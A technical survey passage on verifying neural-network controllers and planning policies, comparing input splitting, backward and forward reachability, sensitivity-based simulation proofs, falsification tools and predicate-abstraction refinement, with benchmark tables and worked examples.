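The greedy order has lower error in five of the six rows, but on the small two-input network with CROWN, its error is more than four times that of the older order. The older order also has lower error on this network when the user wants only lower bounds (0.0013 against 0.0035), and when Fast-Lin, another linear relaxation, replaces CROWN. For the convex hull, the greedy order is better even on this network. Everett and colleagues don't discuss the exception. A greedy rule picks the split that looks best at the moment, and 100 such choices aren't guaranteed to produce the best set of cells.

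The choice of relaxation affects the error far more than the order does. On the small two-input network, switching from interval arithmetic to CROWN cuts the older order's error from 4.06 to 0.012, a factor of about 330. The errors in the last two rows look worse than they are because that network has ten outputs and the excess multiplies across them. An error of 817 corresponds to a box about twice as long as it should be in each dimension.

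### From the network to the closed loop

To verify a closed-loop system, Xiang and colleagues run their algorithm at every control decision. It bounds the commands the network could output, and CORA then computes where those commands could take the plant before the next decision. They tested this on a version of the cruise-control problem in which the controller has two layers of 20 neurons and makes a decision every 0.2 seconds. With 100,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.1, they proved the car safe for five seconds. Their starting set was much smaller than the one in ARCH-COMP, with the lead car starting between 94 and 96 instead of between 90 and 110.

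This approach passes on only the range of commands, so the next state is computed without accounting for how the command depends on the current state. In the earlier example, x_{t+1} = x_t − 0.5·ReLU(x_t), interval arithmetic finds the exact range of the command term without any splitting, but the bound on the next state is still too wide. Splitting the network's input can't help, because the error arises in the plant calculation.

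Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, measured the size of this effect. Their plant has a position and a speed, and a network with only ten hidden neurons sets the acceleration. The error is the area of the computed box divided by the area of the smallest box around the sampled states, minus 1.

| Method | Keeps the state–command link | Starting cells | Time | Error |
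|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, then plant | No | 1 | 0.02 s | 654,556 |
| Xiang and colleagues | No | 1 | 0.89 s | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | Yes | 1 | 0.02 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP | Yes | 16 | 0.26 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | Yes | 1 | 43 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP | Yes | 16 | 670 s | 12 |

Reach-LP, the new method in the 2021 paper, carries CROWN's linear functions through the plant's equations. Reach-SDP, an older method, solves a tighter but much slower optimisation problem. Splitting the network's input, as Xiang and colleagues do, cut the error about ninefold compared with running CROWN and the plant separately. Keeping the link between state and command reduced it far more, even without splitting. The paper's main claim, that Reach-LP is five times tighter and 150 times faster than Reach-SDP, compares Reach-LP with 16 cells, chosen without using samples, to Reach-SDP with one.

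The same paper extends the greedy algorithm to closed loops. The extended algorithm simulates trajectories from random starting states and draws a box around the sampled states at each time step. In each round, it picks the starting cell whose computed set at the final step reaches furthest beyond the final sampled box. If the cell's sets lie inside the sampled boxes at every step, it is finished. Otherwise, the algorithm halves the cell and recomputes the whole run for both halves. This kind of splitting helps in the small example, as the earlier cut at 0.5 showed.

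Everett and colleagues show in plots that the computed sets tighten around the samples as splitting proceeds. But they report no errors or running times for the greedy version, so the paper doesn't establish how much that version improves on a plain grid in a closed loop.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

All these algorithms compute forwards from the initial states. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) starts from the unsafe set and computes which states could lead to it. If none of them is an initial state, the system is safe.

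Running a network backwards is difficult, because a ReLU output of 0 could have come from any negative input. For linear plants, Rober and colleagues get around this as follows:

1. Ignore the network, and find a box that contains every state from which some permitted command leads to the unsafe set in one step.
2. Use CROWN to relax the network over that box.
3. Solve a set of linear programs to find a smaller box, which contains every state that the relaxed network could send into the unsafe set.
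4. Treat the smaller box as the new target and repeat for the step before, while keeping the constraints from the later steps.

The box in step 1 can be large, which makes the relaxation loose, so the algorithm splits it before step 2. It simulates random states from the box and keeps those that reach the unsafe set. The first cut leaves all these failing samples on one side. The algorithm then repeatedly halves whichever piece lies furthest from the failing samples, and stops splitting a piece once the constraints show that no state in it can reach the unsafe set. It doesn't cut inside the box around the failing samples, because the final box has to contain that region.

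On a six-dimensional linear model of a quadrotor, the smallest uniform grid that could prove safety had five divisions per dimension, or 15,625 cells, and took 1,365 seconds. Guided splitting used a budget of 750 cells and took 28 seconds. The paper reports a speed-up of more than 100 times over the group's previous method, which took 3,796 seconds, but part of this comes from solving the linear programs more efficiently and skipping unnecessary ones. Guided splitting accounts for a factor of about 49.

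Backward analysis can also succeed where forward analysis fails. In one test, a robot drives towards an obstacle and steers above or below it, depending on where it starts. The forward method represents the reachable set at each step as a single box, which soon covers both routes and the obstacle between them, so the result is inconclusive. The backward sets stay close to the obstacle and never touch the starting set, which proves the robot safe. The backward computation took 2 seconds with 12 cells, while the forward computation took half a second.

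A nonlinear version of the robot had a flaw. Its network outputs a heading between 0 and 360 degrees, and the robot should head roughly right on both sides of the horizontal axis, which means a heading near 0 just above the axis and near 360 just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere in between it has to output 180, which points the robot left. If the robot is to the right of the obstacle, this sends it into the obstacle. Rober and colleagues noticed that the backward sets extended in an unexpected direction, and simulations from those sets confirmed that some states lead to the obstacle. The robot's starting set was on the other side of the obstacle, so the safety proof still held. They point out that using headings between −180 and 180 degrees would have moved the flaw to the side where the robot starts and made the system unsafe.

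### Meeting in the middle

A backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one, and the overestimation in the computed sets builds up over many steps in either direction. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, divide the time horizon between forward and backward steps. For a car model with 50 steps, they compute 47 steps forwards from the starting set and three steps backwards from the unsafe set. The car is safe if no forward set touches the unsafe set and the last forward set touches none of the backward sets. The user chooses where to divide the horizon.

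This safety check uses no samples. It tightens each backward set repeatedly, using the box from one round as the search region for the next, so the relaxations apply to a smaller area each time. On an aircraft attitude problem, this made the backward sets almost 3,000 times smaller in volume than those from the earlier nonlinear method by Rober and colleagues.

Samples come in when the specification requires the system to reach a goal. The last forward set must then lie inside a set of states that are certain to reach the goal, so an over-approximation won't do. The most successful of the paper's three methods for finding such a set, CRISP, works as follows:

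1. Compute a box that contains every state that could reach the goal.
2. Spread samples evenly through the box and check which of them reach the goal.
3. Find the largest box that fits inside the convex hull of the successful samples.
4. Use forward reachability to check that every state in this box reaches the goal. If the check fails, repeat the search inside the box.

Step 4 ensures soundness, since failing states could lie between the samples. Step 1 makes the sampling practical. An earlier method, BURNS, samples from the whole domain. On the six-dimensional attitude problem, BURNS found no usable set with up to 50 million samples, while CRISP found one for each of the three controllers tested, taking about an hour and a half per controller.

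The table gives the times in seconds for the largest controller on each problem. A single forward run checks both safety and the goal, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Problem | Forward only | FABRIC, safety | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuated cart | 3 | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Car | 2,928 | 409 | 385 | 793 |
| Aircraft attitude | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 | 14,841 |

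FABRIC is 3.7 times as fast as the forward run on the car, but takes about eight times as long on the cart, where the forward run takes only three seconds. On the aircraft, it is faster when proving safety alone but takes about twice as long when proving both properties together. FABRIC therefore sped up the safety proofs on the two harder problems, the car and the aircraft.

### Splitting where the boxes grow

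Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) choose where to split without samples in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. They prove a limit on the width of a computed box that depends on the width of the starting cell, the error in the network bounds, and how quickly trajectories of the closed-loop system spread apart in that region. This limit grows exponentially with time, so rapid widening is an early sign that a box will become too wide.

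Their algorithm computes each box over the first part of the interval between two control decisions and uses how much the box has widened to estimate its width at the end of the interval. For example, a box that widens by 10% in the first tenth of the interval would end up 2.6 times as wide if the growth is exponential. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the algorithm goes back to the start of the interval and splits the box there. It can therefore split partway through a run, whereas the closed-loop greedy algorithm always returns to the starting set.

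The method also analyzes the network fewer times. CROWN's linear bounds for a large cell remain valid for every smaller cell inside it, so the cells split from it can share those bounds. Smaller cells still get tighter output bounds, because the algorithm evaluates the shared linear functions over a narrower range. On one benchmark, the method was 33% more accurate than the best existing partitioning algorithms in a quarter of the time.

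A box's width is a less direct guide to which cells to split than a comparison with simulated samples. A box becomes wide when the real trajectories spread apart, even if the bounds are perfect, and a width limit can't separate this spread from approximation error as a comparison with samples can. However, the reachability computation already produces the width, while the number of samples needed to cover a set grows quickly with its dimension.

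### When the sampled box contains an unsafe region

Once a cell's output fits inside the sampled box, splitting the cell further can't make the overall box any smaller, so the stopping rule is right when the goal is the tightest possible box. A safety proof, however, must show that no cell's output touches the unsafe set. For that goal, the rule can stop too early if the sampled box contains an unsafe region that none of the samples has reached.

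Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two outputs, x and |x|. It computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and its outputs trace a V. Suppose a pair of outputs is unsafe if the first is between 0.3 and 0.35 and the second is between 0.45 and 0.5. These unsafe pairs form a small square just above the right arm of the V. The smallest box containing the outputs sampled at x = −1, 0 and 1 is [−1, 1] × [0, 1].

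For the whole input range, interval arithmetic bounds |x| by [0, 2]. This reaches outside the sampled box, so the algorithm splits at 0. The two halves give [−1, 0] × [0, 1] and [0, 1] × [0, 1], which both fit inside the sampled box, so the algorithm stops. Their union, [−1, 1] × [0, 1], is the tightest box that contains all the outputs, but it also contains the unsafe region, so the safety check is inconclusive. Three more splits, at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, would have proved the network safe.

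More samples wouldn't help, because the sampled box is already exact. Random samples would give a slightly smaller box and cause a few extra splits, but they still wouldn't split the cell [0.25, 0.5], whose output box covers the unsafe region.

The robot that steers around an obstacle is a more realistic case. Some samples pass above the obstacle and others below, so the sampled box covers it. The closed-loop greedy algorithm would accept any cell whose computed sets lie inside the sampled boxes, even if those sets overlap the obstacle. Using the convex hull as the target doesn't help, because the hull also contains the obstacle, which lies between the two groups of samples.

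The problem does not arise when the specification is a single linear inequality and the verifier bounds the quantity that the inequality constrains. In the cruise-control benchmark, this quantity is the gap minus 10 minus 1.4 times the follower's speed, and it must never fall below zero. If the lowest sampled value is 0.7, any cell with a computed lower bound of at least 0.7 is safe and needs no further splitting.

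Bounding gap and speed separately reintroduces the problem. Suppose one sample has a gap of 50 and a speed of 28, and another has a gap of 52 and a speed of 29.5. The required gaps are 49.2 and 51.3, so both samples are safe. The box around them also contains a gap of 50 at a speed of 29.5, which is unsafe.

The rule can also stop too late. On the robot arm, it kept splitting cells whose outputs were outside the sampled box but still well inside the safe region. Testing each cell against the unsafe set, as branch and bound does, fixes both faults. On the arm, this test would never need more cells than testing against the sampled box, because the whole box lies in the safe region. The greedy order also needs to use the unsafe set, splitting next the cell whose outputs reach deepest into it.

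The backward algorithm of Rober and colleagues is already guided by the unsafe set, but it has a related weakness because it encloses all the states that could fail at a given step in one box. If the failing states form two groups with the starting set between them, that box overlaps the starting set however finely the algorithm splits. The failing samples could prove some inconclusive cases unsafe, since any that lie in the starting set are confirmed failures. The algorithm already simulates these samples but uses them only to decide where to split.

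## Turning single simulations into proofs with sensitivity bounds

In these splitting methods, samples only guide the search for a proof. A simulation can become part of the proof if we know how fast trajectories from nearby states can drift apart. For example, if a simulated trajectory stays at least 0.3 away from the unsafe set, and every trajectory from a nearby starting state stays less than 0.3 away from the simulated one, all of those starting states are safe.

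### How one simulation covers a ball of starting states

Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan (2013), in *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions*, call a bound on this drift a discrepancy function. A common form is

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ K · e^(λt) · ‖x(0) − y(0)‖,

where x and y are any two trajectories of the system. The rate λ is positive if trajectories may spread apart and negative if they converge. The constant K allows for some spreading early on, even when the trajectories later converge. Given such a function, the method works as follows:

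1. Cover the starting set with balls of radius δ.
2. Simulate the system from the centre of each ball.
3. Enlarge the simulated trajectory on all sides by the greatest drift that the discrepancy function allows. The resulting tube contains every trajectory that starts in the ball.
4. If the tube avoids the unsafe set, the whole ball is safe, so remove it.
5. If the simulation fails, stop and report that the system is unsafe.
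6. Otherwise halve δ, cover the remaining starting states with smaller balls and repeat.

To allow for numerical error, the simulator returns a chain of small regions that together contain the exact trajectory, including the stretches between time steps. The centre of a ball can lie slightly outside the starting set, so in step 5 the algorithm reports a failure only if, at some point, the full width of the tube lies inside the unsafe set. Every trajectory from the ball then fails, including those from permitted starting states.

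Duggirala and colleagues prove that the method is sound and that it finishes whenever the system is unsafe or is safe by some margin.

### How many simulations a proof takes

Suppose the distance between trajectories grows by a factor of at most e^(0.5t), the run lasts two seconds, and every simulated trajectory stays at least 0.3 from the unsafe set. Distances can then grow by a factor of at most e, or about 2.72, so a ball of initial states with radius δ needs a tube of radius 2.72δ. The tube avoids the unsafe set if δ is below 0.3/2.72, or about 0.11. One simulation therefore covers an interval of initial states about 0.22 wide, and five cover an interval of length 1.

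Covering a four-dimensional unit cube with a grid takes five simulations along each dimension, or 625 in total, if distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate. Each "ball" is then a small cube. Duggirala and colleagues use straight-line distance, so their balls are round and must overlap to leave no gaps. The grid then needs ten simulations along each dimension, or 10,000 in total.

The table uses cube-shaped balls and shows how the count depends on the growth and the margin.

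| Growth over the run | Margin | Radius covered | Unit interval | Four-dimensional cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.30 | 2 | 16 |
| 2.72 (two seconds) | 0.3 | 0.11 | 5 | 625 |
| 7.39 (four seconds) | 0.3 | 0.041 | 13 | 28,561 |
| 2.72 (two seconds) | 0.03 | 0.011 | 46 | 4.5 million |

The last row applies if the whole grid has to be as fine as a near-failing trajectory requires. A verifier that splits only the balls that fail the check saves more when fewer starting states come close to failing.

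Suppose a system stays wherever it starts in the four-dimensional unit cube, and the verifier has only the loose sensitivity bound e^(0.5t). In one version, a state is unsafe if its first coordinate is at least 1.03, so every start on one face of the cube has a margin of only 0.03. In the other, a state is unsafe only if all four coordinates are at least 1.03, so only starts near one corner come that close. If each split halves a cell in all four dimensions, a uniform grid needs 1,048,576 cells in either version. Splitting only where the check fails needs 70,216 cells in the first version and 76 in the second.

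The time of the near miss matters too. If the trajectory comes closest after half a second, distances have grown by a factor of only 1.28, and a margin of 0.3 allows a radius of 0.23. The 2013 algorithm can't use this, because it enlarges the whole trajectory by the greatest drift during the run.

### Finding a bound that holds

The simplest proved bound uses the system's Lipschitz constant L. The rates of change at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between them, so the distance between two trajectories grows by at most a factor of e^(Lt) over time t. This bound can be very loose because it ignores any tendency of the trajectories to converge.

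Duggirala and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit whose oscillations die out. Its Lipschitz constant is 2.92, which allows the distance between trajectories to grow about 33-fold in 1.2 seconds, although the trajectories actually converge. A safety proof with this bound took 70 simulations. The proof took only ten with either of two bounds from control theory that account for the convergence.

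The group's tool, C2E2, was faster than the established reachability tools Flow* and Ariadne on all five benchmarks where the group compared them. On a pair of coupled oscillators with four state variables, C2E2 ran 62 simulations in 1.4 seconds, while Flow* took 91 seconds and Ariadne 271. These times exclude finding the discrepancy functions, which the researchers took from earlier papers or derived by hand. None of the benchmarks has a neural controller.

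The initial radius also affects the running time. On a single oscillator, C2E2 needed 96 simulations when it started with a radius of 0.5, because it wasted many on balls that were too large. It needed 17 with a radius of 0.2, but 120 with a radius of 0.01, which was finer than necessary.

*C2E2* (Duggirala, Mitra and colleagues, 2015) extended the tool to systems that switch modes when their state meets some condition. Sometimes only part of a tube meets the condition, so C2E2 records whether the system certainly or only possibly reaches each later region. Only regions it certainly reaches can count as failures. Confirming a failure usually took much less time than proving safety, because one failing ball ends the search. For a model of a heart cell with a pacemaker, C2E2 took 1.9 seconds on an unsafe version and 17.7 seconds on a safe one. On a nonlinear navigation problem, it took 4.9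 and 124 seconds, respectively.

Users had to supply K and λ for every mode. *Progress on powertrain verification challenge with C2E2* (Fan, Duggirala and colleagues, 2015) reduced this work by adding an algorithm that computes the discrepancy of nonlinear systems during verification.

Neural controllers make tight bounds harder to find. If the controller acts continuously, one upper bound on the closed loop's Lipschitz constant is the plant's constant plus the product of the network's steepest slope and the plant's sensitivity to commands. Suppose the plant's constant is 0.5, its sensitivity is 1, and the only proved limit on the network's slope is 10. This bound allows distances between trajectories to grow by a factor of e^21, more than a billion, in two seconds. The actual growth may be far smaller, since a good controller often pulls trajectories together, but a bound based only on the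 steepest slope can't account for this.

A bound on drift can also relate the behavior of a system under two different controllers. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) replaces a safety controller with a neural network that imitates it. The paper assumes a limit on the difference between the two controllers' commands and derives a limit on how far apart the two systems can drift from the same starting state. Enlarging the neural system's reachable boxes by this distance gives an over-approximation of the states the original system can reach. This is a proof only if the assumed limit on the commands holds.

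### Learning the bound from simulations

Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, estimate the discrepancy function from simulations, so their tool needs no equations for the plant. It needs only a simulator and a description of when the system can switch modes. Taking logarithms turns the bound into

ln(distance at time t / distance at the start) ≤ λt + ln K.

The right-hand side is a straight line in t. Each pair of simulated trajectories gives one point per time step. Of the lines that lie on or above all the points, DryVR chooses the one that is lowest at the end of the run, to keep the tubes narrow.

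Fan and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee for this line. If ε is the share of possible points that may lie above it, and q is the accepted risk of missing that target, they require at least

(1/ε) · ln(1/q)

randomly drawn points. For ε = 1% and q = 5%, this comes to 300. Their short proof treats the line as fixed before sampling, but DryVR chooses it after seeing the points. The standard bound for fitting two unknowns in this way gives 473. Both figures also assume independent points, whereas points from the same simulation are closely related, so thousands of time steps don't count as thousands of samples.

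In tests, bounds learned from more than ten simulations held for 96% of the points from 1,000 new simulations, and those learned from more than 20 held for over 99.9%. After a quick search for failures with random simulations, DryVR builds tubes and splits the starting set much as C2E2 does. It proved five driving and engine-control scenarios safe and found three unsafe, each in under four minutes. The proofs depend on the learned bounds. In one scenario, a car overtakes another. DryVR declared this safe after four refinements when the other car started 14 to 16 units along the road, but found a failure after five refinements when that car started at 4 to 6.5 units.

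### Steering a trajectory towards failure

A discrepancy function gives only the size of the drift. In the calculation above, if distances grow exactly 2.72-fold, shifting the starting state by 0.11 moves the final state by 0.3. With several state variables, we also need to know which direction to shift the starting state to turn a near-failing trajectory into a failing one.

*NeuralExplorer* (Goyal and Duggirala, 2020) trains a neural network, separate from the controller, to estimate this shift, which it calls the inverse sensitivity. The network learns from pairs of simulated trajectories to predict the difference between their starting states from the difference between their states at time t. The method picks a target state, such as a random point in the unsafe set, and simulates a trajectory from a random start. The network then estimates the shift in the starting state that would bring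 the trajectory to the target at the chosen time. A new simulation from the shifted start shows how close the trajectory comes to the target, and the process repeats.

Two of the 14 benchmarks have neural controllers. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the average distance left after one correction was 10% to 67% of the original, depending on the target. After five corrections, it was 2% to 13%. In searches for failures, the method needed fewer simulations than S-TaLiRo in some examples, but S-TaLiRo was faster in others.

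NeuralExplorer often stalls near the target. Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), in *NExG*, suggest that this is because the network's error doesn't shrink to zero as the required shift does. Close to the target, the error can be larger than the shift. Their new method trains the network only on small shifts and uses it only to predict their direction. Each move covers a fraction s of the distance to the target, and the method makes p moves between simulations. If the directions and sizes were exact, the distance would shrink by a factor of 1 − sp with each simulation.

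On one two-variable system, the trajectory started 0.43 from the target and had to come within 0.004. With s = 0.01 and p = 1, the formula predicts 466 simulations, and the method took 528. With p = 10, it predicts 45, and the method took 52.

For an imperfect network, Goyal and colleagues prove that the distance after k simulations is at most

(1 − s·p·g)^k · d₀ + r/s, with g = 1 − ε·R.

Here d₀ is the initial distance and ε is the network's relative error. R is the ratio of the most to the least that the system can stretch distances by the chosen time. The term r depends on the part of the error that remains even for tiny shifts, so the trajectory may only come within r/s of the target. The result also requires g to be positive. For a network with a relative error of 10%, for example, R must be below 10.

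The experiments don't show that these conditions hold. The trained networks had average relative errors between 4% and 17%, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. The theorem also assumes that the starting state can move anywhere, while a search for failures must keep it inside the permitted starting set.

NExG's results are still much better than NeuralExplorer's. Across 20 systems with neural controllers, NeuralExplorer used between 10 and 30 simulations on average and left 4% to 23% of the original distance. NExG used between 4 and 17 and left less than 4% on every system.

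Goyal and colleagues also compared NExG with S-TaLiRo on the same systems. The table gives averages over 250 runs for some of these systems. A negative margin means the trajectory enters the unsafe set.

| System | S-TaLiRo simulations | S-TaLiRo margin | NExG simulations | NExG margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH system, 2 variables | 8 | −0.02 | 4 | −0.014 |
| Unicycle | 81 | 0.009 | 4 | −0.01 |
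| Double pendulum | 55 | −0.002 | 8 | −0.007 |
| Cruise control, 3 layers | 150 | 0.10 | 15 | −0.001 |
| Cruise control, 10 layers | 145 | 0.14 | 34 | 0.015 |

NExG had a negative average margin on 17 of the 20 systems, and S-TaLiRo did on nine. An average can hide both successes and failures, so these are not counts of the systems where each tool ever found a failure.

The counts for NExG also leave out the 440 simulations that provide its training data. Including them, NExG needs 455 simulations for the first unsafe set on the three-layer cruise controller, compared with 150 for S-TaLiRo. The trained network doesn't depend on the unsafe set, so it can be reused for others. If each further set took as many new simulations as the first, excluding training, NExG would need fewer in total from the fourth set onwards.

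The two tools can also work together. In one case, S-TaLiRo found no failure in 100 simulations. Goyal and colleagues gave NExG the trajectory that had come closest to the unsafe set, and NExG reached the set on its fourth trajectory.

### What a learned bound can establish

An error in a learned bound matters much more for a proof than for a search. Suppose DryVR learns that distances grow at most 2.72-fold, but from a few starting states they grow fourfold. A ball of radius 0.1 gets a tube of radius 0.27, which fits within a margin of 0.3. But real trajectories can drift by 0.4, so one may fail even though the tube shows no failure. Fan and colleagues' soundness theorem therefore assumes that every learned bound is correct.

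Neural controllers can have small regions where this happens. For example, the robot with the faulty heading output turned left only from a thin strip of states. If such a strip held 0.1% of the starting states, 20 random simulations would have only a 2% chance of including one that starts in it. A bound learned from simulations outside the strip could easily be too small for the trajectories that fail, and a guarantee that covers 99% of random points allows this exception.

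In NExG, a wrong estimate only wastes simulations. NExG uses the network to choose a candidate starting state and the simulator to check whether the trajectory fails, so a reported failure is as trustworthy as the simulation.

If NExG doesn't reach a target, the system may still be able to reach it. In one test, Goyal and colleagues drew a box around an estimate of the reachable set and chose 200 random points in it as targets. NExG reached 137 of them. Most of its attempts at the other 63 ended at the edge of the starting set, which suggests that many of those points are unreachable, but NExG can't prove it.

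Learned sensitivity can still help a proof by suggesting where to simulate or split next, as long as a proved bound sets the width of the tube. None of these papers tests that combination on a neural controller.

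## Splitting abstract states where a neural planning policy disagrees

Bounds on drift suit plants with continuous states. Other neural controllers choose from a short list of actions in systems whose state is described by a few integers. A verifier can return to the original refinement loop for these controllers, because it again has abstract paths to replay and a finite number of states to separate. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) presents such a loop for planning policies. Some of these policies solve the 8-puzzle, in which the state gives the position of each numbered tile and the network chooses a tile to move.

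### Grouping states by yes-or-no conditions

Every variable in these problems is a bounded integer. Each action has one or more rules. Each rule has a guard, which is a linear condition the state must meet, and an update, which changes the variables. When several rules for the same action apply, any of them may take effect, so a safety proof must cover them all. The benchmarks use overlapping rules to model moves that sometimes fail. The network has one output per action, and the policy takes the action with the highest output. If no rule for that action applies, the run stops.

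Predicate abstraction groups states by which conditions, called predicates, they satisfy. States that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state, so n predicates produce at most 2^n abstract states. The rules determine the arrows between abstract states in the same way as in the twelve-state system.

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) gives a small example with two variables, x and y, between 0 and 5. The only predicate is x ≥ y, and one rule reduces x by 1 whenever x ≥ y. The rule takes the state x = 1, y = 1 to x = 0, y = 1, so the abstraction has a transition from the abstract state where x ≥ y is true to the one where it is false.

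Their method, policy predicate abstraction, keeps an arrow only if the network chooses the arrow's action in at least one of the states where that action can cause the move. In the example, only the five states with x = y ≥ 1 can cross from "yes" to "no". If the network chooses a different action in all five, the method removes the arrow.

To test an arrow, the verifier uses a constraint solver to search for a state that meets all these conditions. Each query contains one copy of the network, whereas bounded model checking, which searches for failing paths up to a given length, needs one copy per step. For a network with two layers of 64 ReLUs, the query for an arrow contains 128 ReLUs, and bounded model checking of a ten-step path requires 1,280.

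Even a single copy of the network can overwhelm a general solver, so the verifier first lets the integer variables take real values and calls Marabou, a solver specialised for neural networks. If no real solution exists, no integer solution does either. If Marabou returns a fractional value such as x = 2.4, the verifier again uses branch and bound, trying x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 separately.

In the 2022 experiments, people supplied the predicates by hand, and the running time depended heavily on how many there were. Each query takes a long time when there are too few predicates, because it covers a large region of the network's inputs, but the number of abstract states grows very large when there are too many. The 2023 loop starts with no predicates and finds them automatically.

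### Replaying a path and repairing the abstraction

Even in ordinary predicate abstraction, an abstract path to an unsafe state can be spurious because the rules don't allow it. With a neural policy, a path can also be spurious when the rules allow every step, because the network chooses a different action in the state that the system actually reaches. The abstraction includes the failing step because the network chooses the required action in another concrete state within the same abstract state. Vinzent and colleagues call this policy-induced spuriousness.

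Their loop handles both cases as follows:

1. Search the abstraction for a path from a start state to an unsafe state. If there is none, the policy is safe.
2. Take the sequence of rules along the path and ignore the network. Ask the solver whether any start state can follow the first rule, then the first two, and so on, up to the unsafe state.
3. If the sequence breaks down at some point, a guard, or the unsafe condition itself, can't hold there. Add that condition as a predicate, together with its weakest preconditions, and return to step 1.
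4. Otherwise the solver returns one concrete path. Run the network on each of its states. If the network chooses the required action every time, the path is a confirmed failure.
5. If not, go to the first state where the network disagrees. Add predicates that separate this state from others, together with their weakest preconditions, and return to step 1.

The weakest precondition of a condition is what must hold before an update for the condition to hold after it. The verifier finds it by substitution. If a rule replaces d with d − 1, then d > 2 holds afterwards exactly when d > 3 holds beforehand. Adding these preconditions to the abstraction lets it track which start states lead to each side of a new split.

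Vinzent and colleagues offer two repairs for step 5. One, concretization exclusion, separates the state where the network disagreed from every other state. If a variable is 4 in that state, this repair adds the predicates "at most 3" and "at least 5" for it, and corresponding predicates for every other variable.

Witness splitting compares the state where the network disagreed with a second state, the witness, which the solver found when it tested the arrow. Both lie in the same abstract state, but the network chooses the required action in the witness. For each variable in which the two states differ, the repair adds one predicate that is true in the state where the network disagreed and false in the witness.

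### A truck that must stay in its depot

Suppose a truck must not leave its depot. Its state consists of its distance to the destination, d, its fuel, f, and whether it has left, where d and f are both between 0 and 5. The network outputs "drive" if f ≥ d and "wait" otherwise. The truck starts with d = 4 and f = 2, and waiting doesn't change the state, so it never leaves.

At first, the abstraction distinguishes only "in the depot" from "gone". The solver finds that the network would drive with d = 2 and f = 5, so there is an arrow from "in the depot" to "gone". In the actual start state, (4, 2), the network waits. Witness splitting therefore adds the predicates d > 2 and f < 5, which are both true at (4, 2) and false at (2, 5). The network would still drive in some states that share an abstract state with (4, 2), so the loop continues.

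| Round | Witness (d, f) | Predicates added | States still grouped with (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5) | d > 2, f < 5 | d from 3 to 5, f from 0 to 4 |
| 2 | (4, 4) | f < 4 | d from 3 to 5, f from 0 to 3 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | d > 3, f < 3 | d from 4 to 5, f from 0 to 2 |

After the third round, every state in the group has less fuel than distance, so the arrow to "gone" disappears and the proof is complete. The number of rounds depends on which witnesses the solver returns. If it had returned (3, 3) first, one round would have been enough.

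Concretization exclusion also needs only one round here, because it isolates (4, 2), the only start state. If the truck can instead start in any of the 15 states with less fuel than distance, the states (4, 3) and (4, 4) must end up in different groups, and so must (4, 3) and (3, 3). The same applies all along the diagonal, so either repair has to split every pair of neighbouring values of d and of f. That takes ten predicates and puts each of the 36 combinations of d and f in its own group, although the single predicate f ≥ d would have separated all the pairs that must be kept apart.

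Both repairs use only predicates that compare one variable with a constant, because the solver can handle these easily. Vinzent and colleagues leave a more accurate description of the network's decision boundary to future work.

### Why one concrete path per round is enough

Step 4 tests only one concrete path. Another start state might follow the same rules with the network agreeing at every step, in which case the abstract path is real and the loop has wrongly treated it as spurious. Ruling this out would take a query with a copy of the network for every step, which the method is designed to avoid.

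The mistake only delays the answer. Every refined abstraction is still an over-approximation, so it contains the real failing path, and the loop can't verify the policy as safe.

The loop can't run forever either, because each round separates at least two concrete states that used to share an abstract state. To see why, consider the witnesses along an abstract path. Each arrow has its own witness, and the state that one witness moves to needn't be the state where the next witness begins. The two only have to share an abstract state. After a refinement, one of two things must be true:

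- The new predicates separate the two states at one of these joins.
- All the joins still hold. The new predicates then have the same answers at every stage of the chain of witnesses as they would along a real path. The chain ends in a state where the new condition is false, while the concrete path from step 4 ends in one where it is true. The weakest precondition therefore separates their start states.

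A system with N states allows at most N − 1 such separations. The truck has 72 states if we count whether it has left as part of the state, so the loop ends within 71 rounds. If every state ends up in its own group, the abstraction is exact and checking one path is a complete test. Vinzent and colleagues conclude that their loop always ends with a proof or a confirmed failure, given enough time and memory.

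### Results on 27 policies

The experiments used three planning problems. In Blocksworld, the policy moves blocks and must not leave too many on the table. In the 8-puzzle, certain tile positions are unsafe. In Transport, a truck delivers packages across a bridge with limited capacity. Each version of a problem has three networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Some Blocksworld and 8-puzzle policies account for move costs, and others ignore them.

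With witness splitting and a limit of 12 hours per policy, the loop proved 14 of the 27 policies safe, found failures in six, and left seven undecided. The quickest proof took 9 seconds, and two took more than 11 hours. The completeness theorem also applies to the undecided policies, but it gives no useful bound on the time needed.

Vinzent and colleagues compared their tool with six methods in nuXmv, a general model checker, after translating the networks into its input language. Five of the six can prove safety in principle, but none proved any policy safe. Two of the five, including nuXmv's standard CEGAR loop with predicate abstraction, didn't finish on any policy. The comparison is more even on the six unsafe policies. The table gives times in seconds.

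| Unsafe policy | Actions before failure | Witness splitting | Concretization exclusion | Fastest nuXmv method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, ignores cost, 16 neurons | 2 | 281 | 222 | 17 |
| 8-puzzle, considers cost, 16 neurons | 4 | 8,039 | 7,383 | 811 |
| 8 blocks, considers cost, 16 neurons | 2 | 169 | 10 | 8 |
| Transport, 16 neurons | 1 | 1.3 | 335 | 246 |
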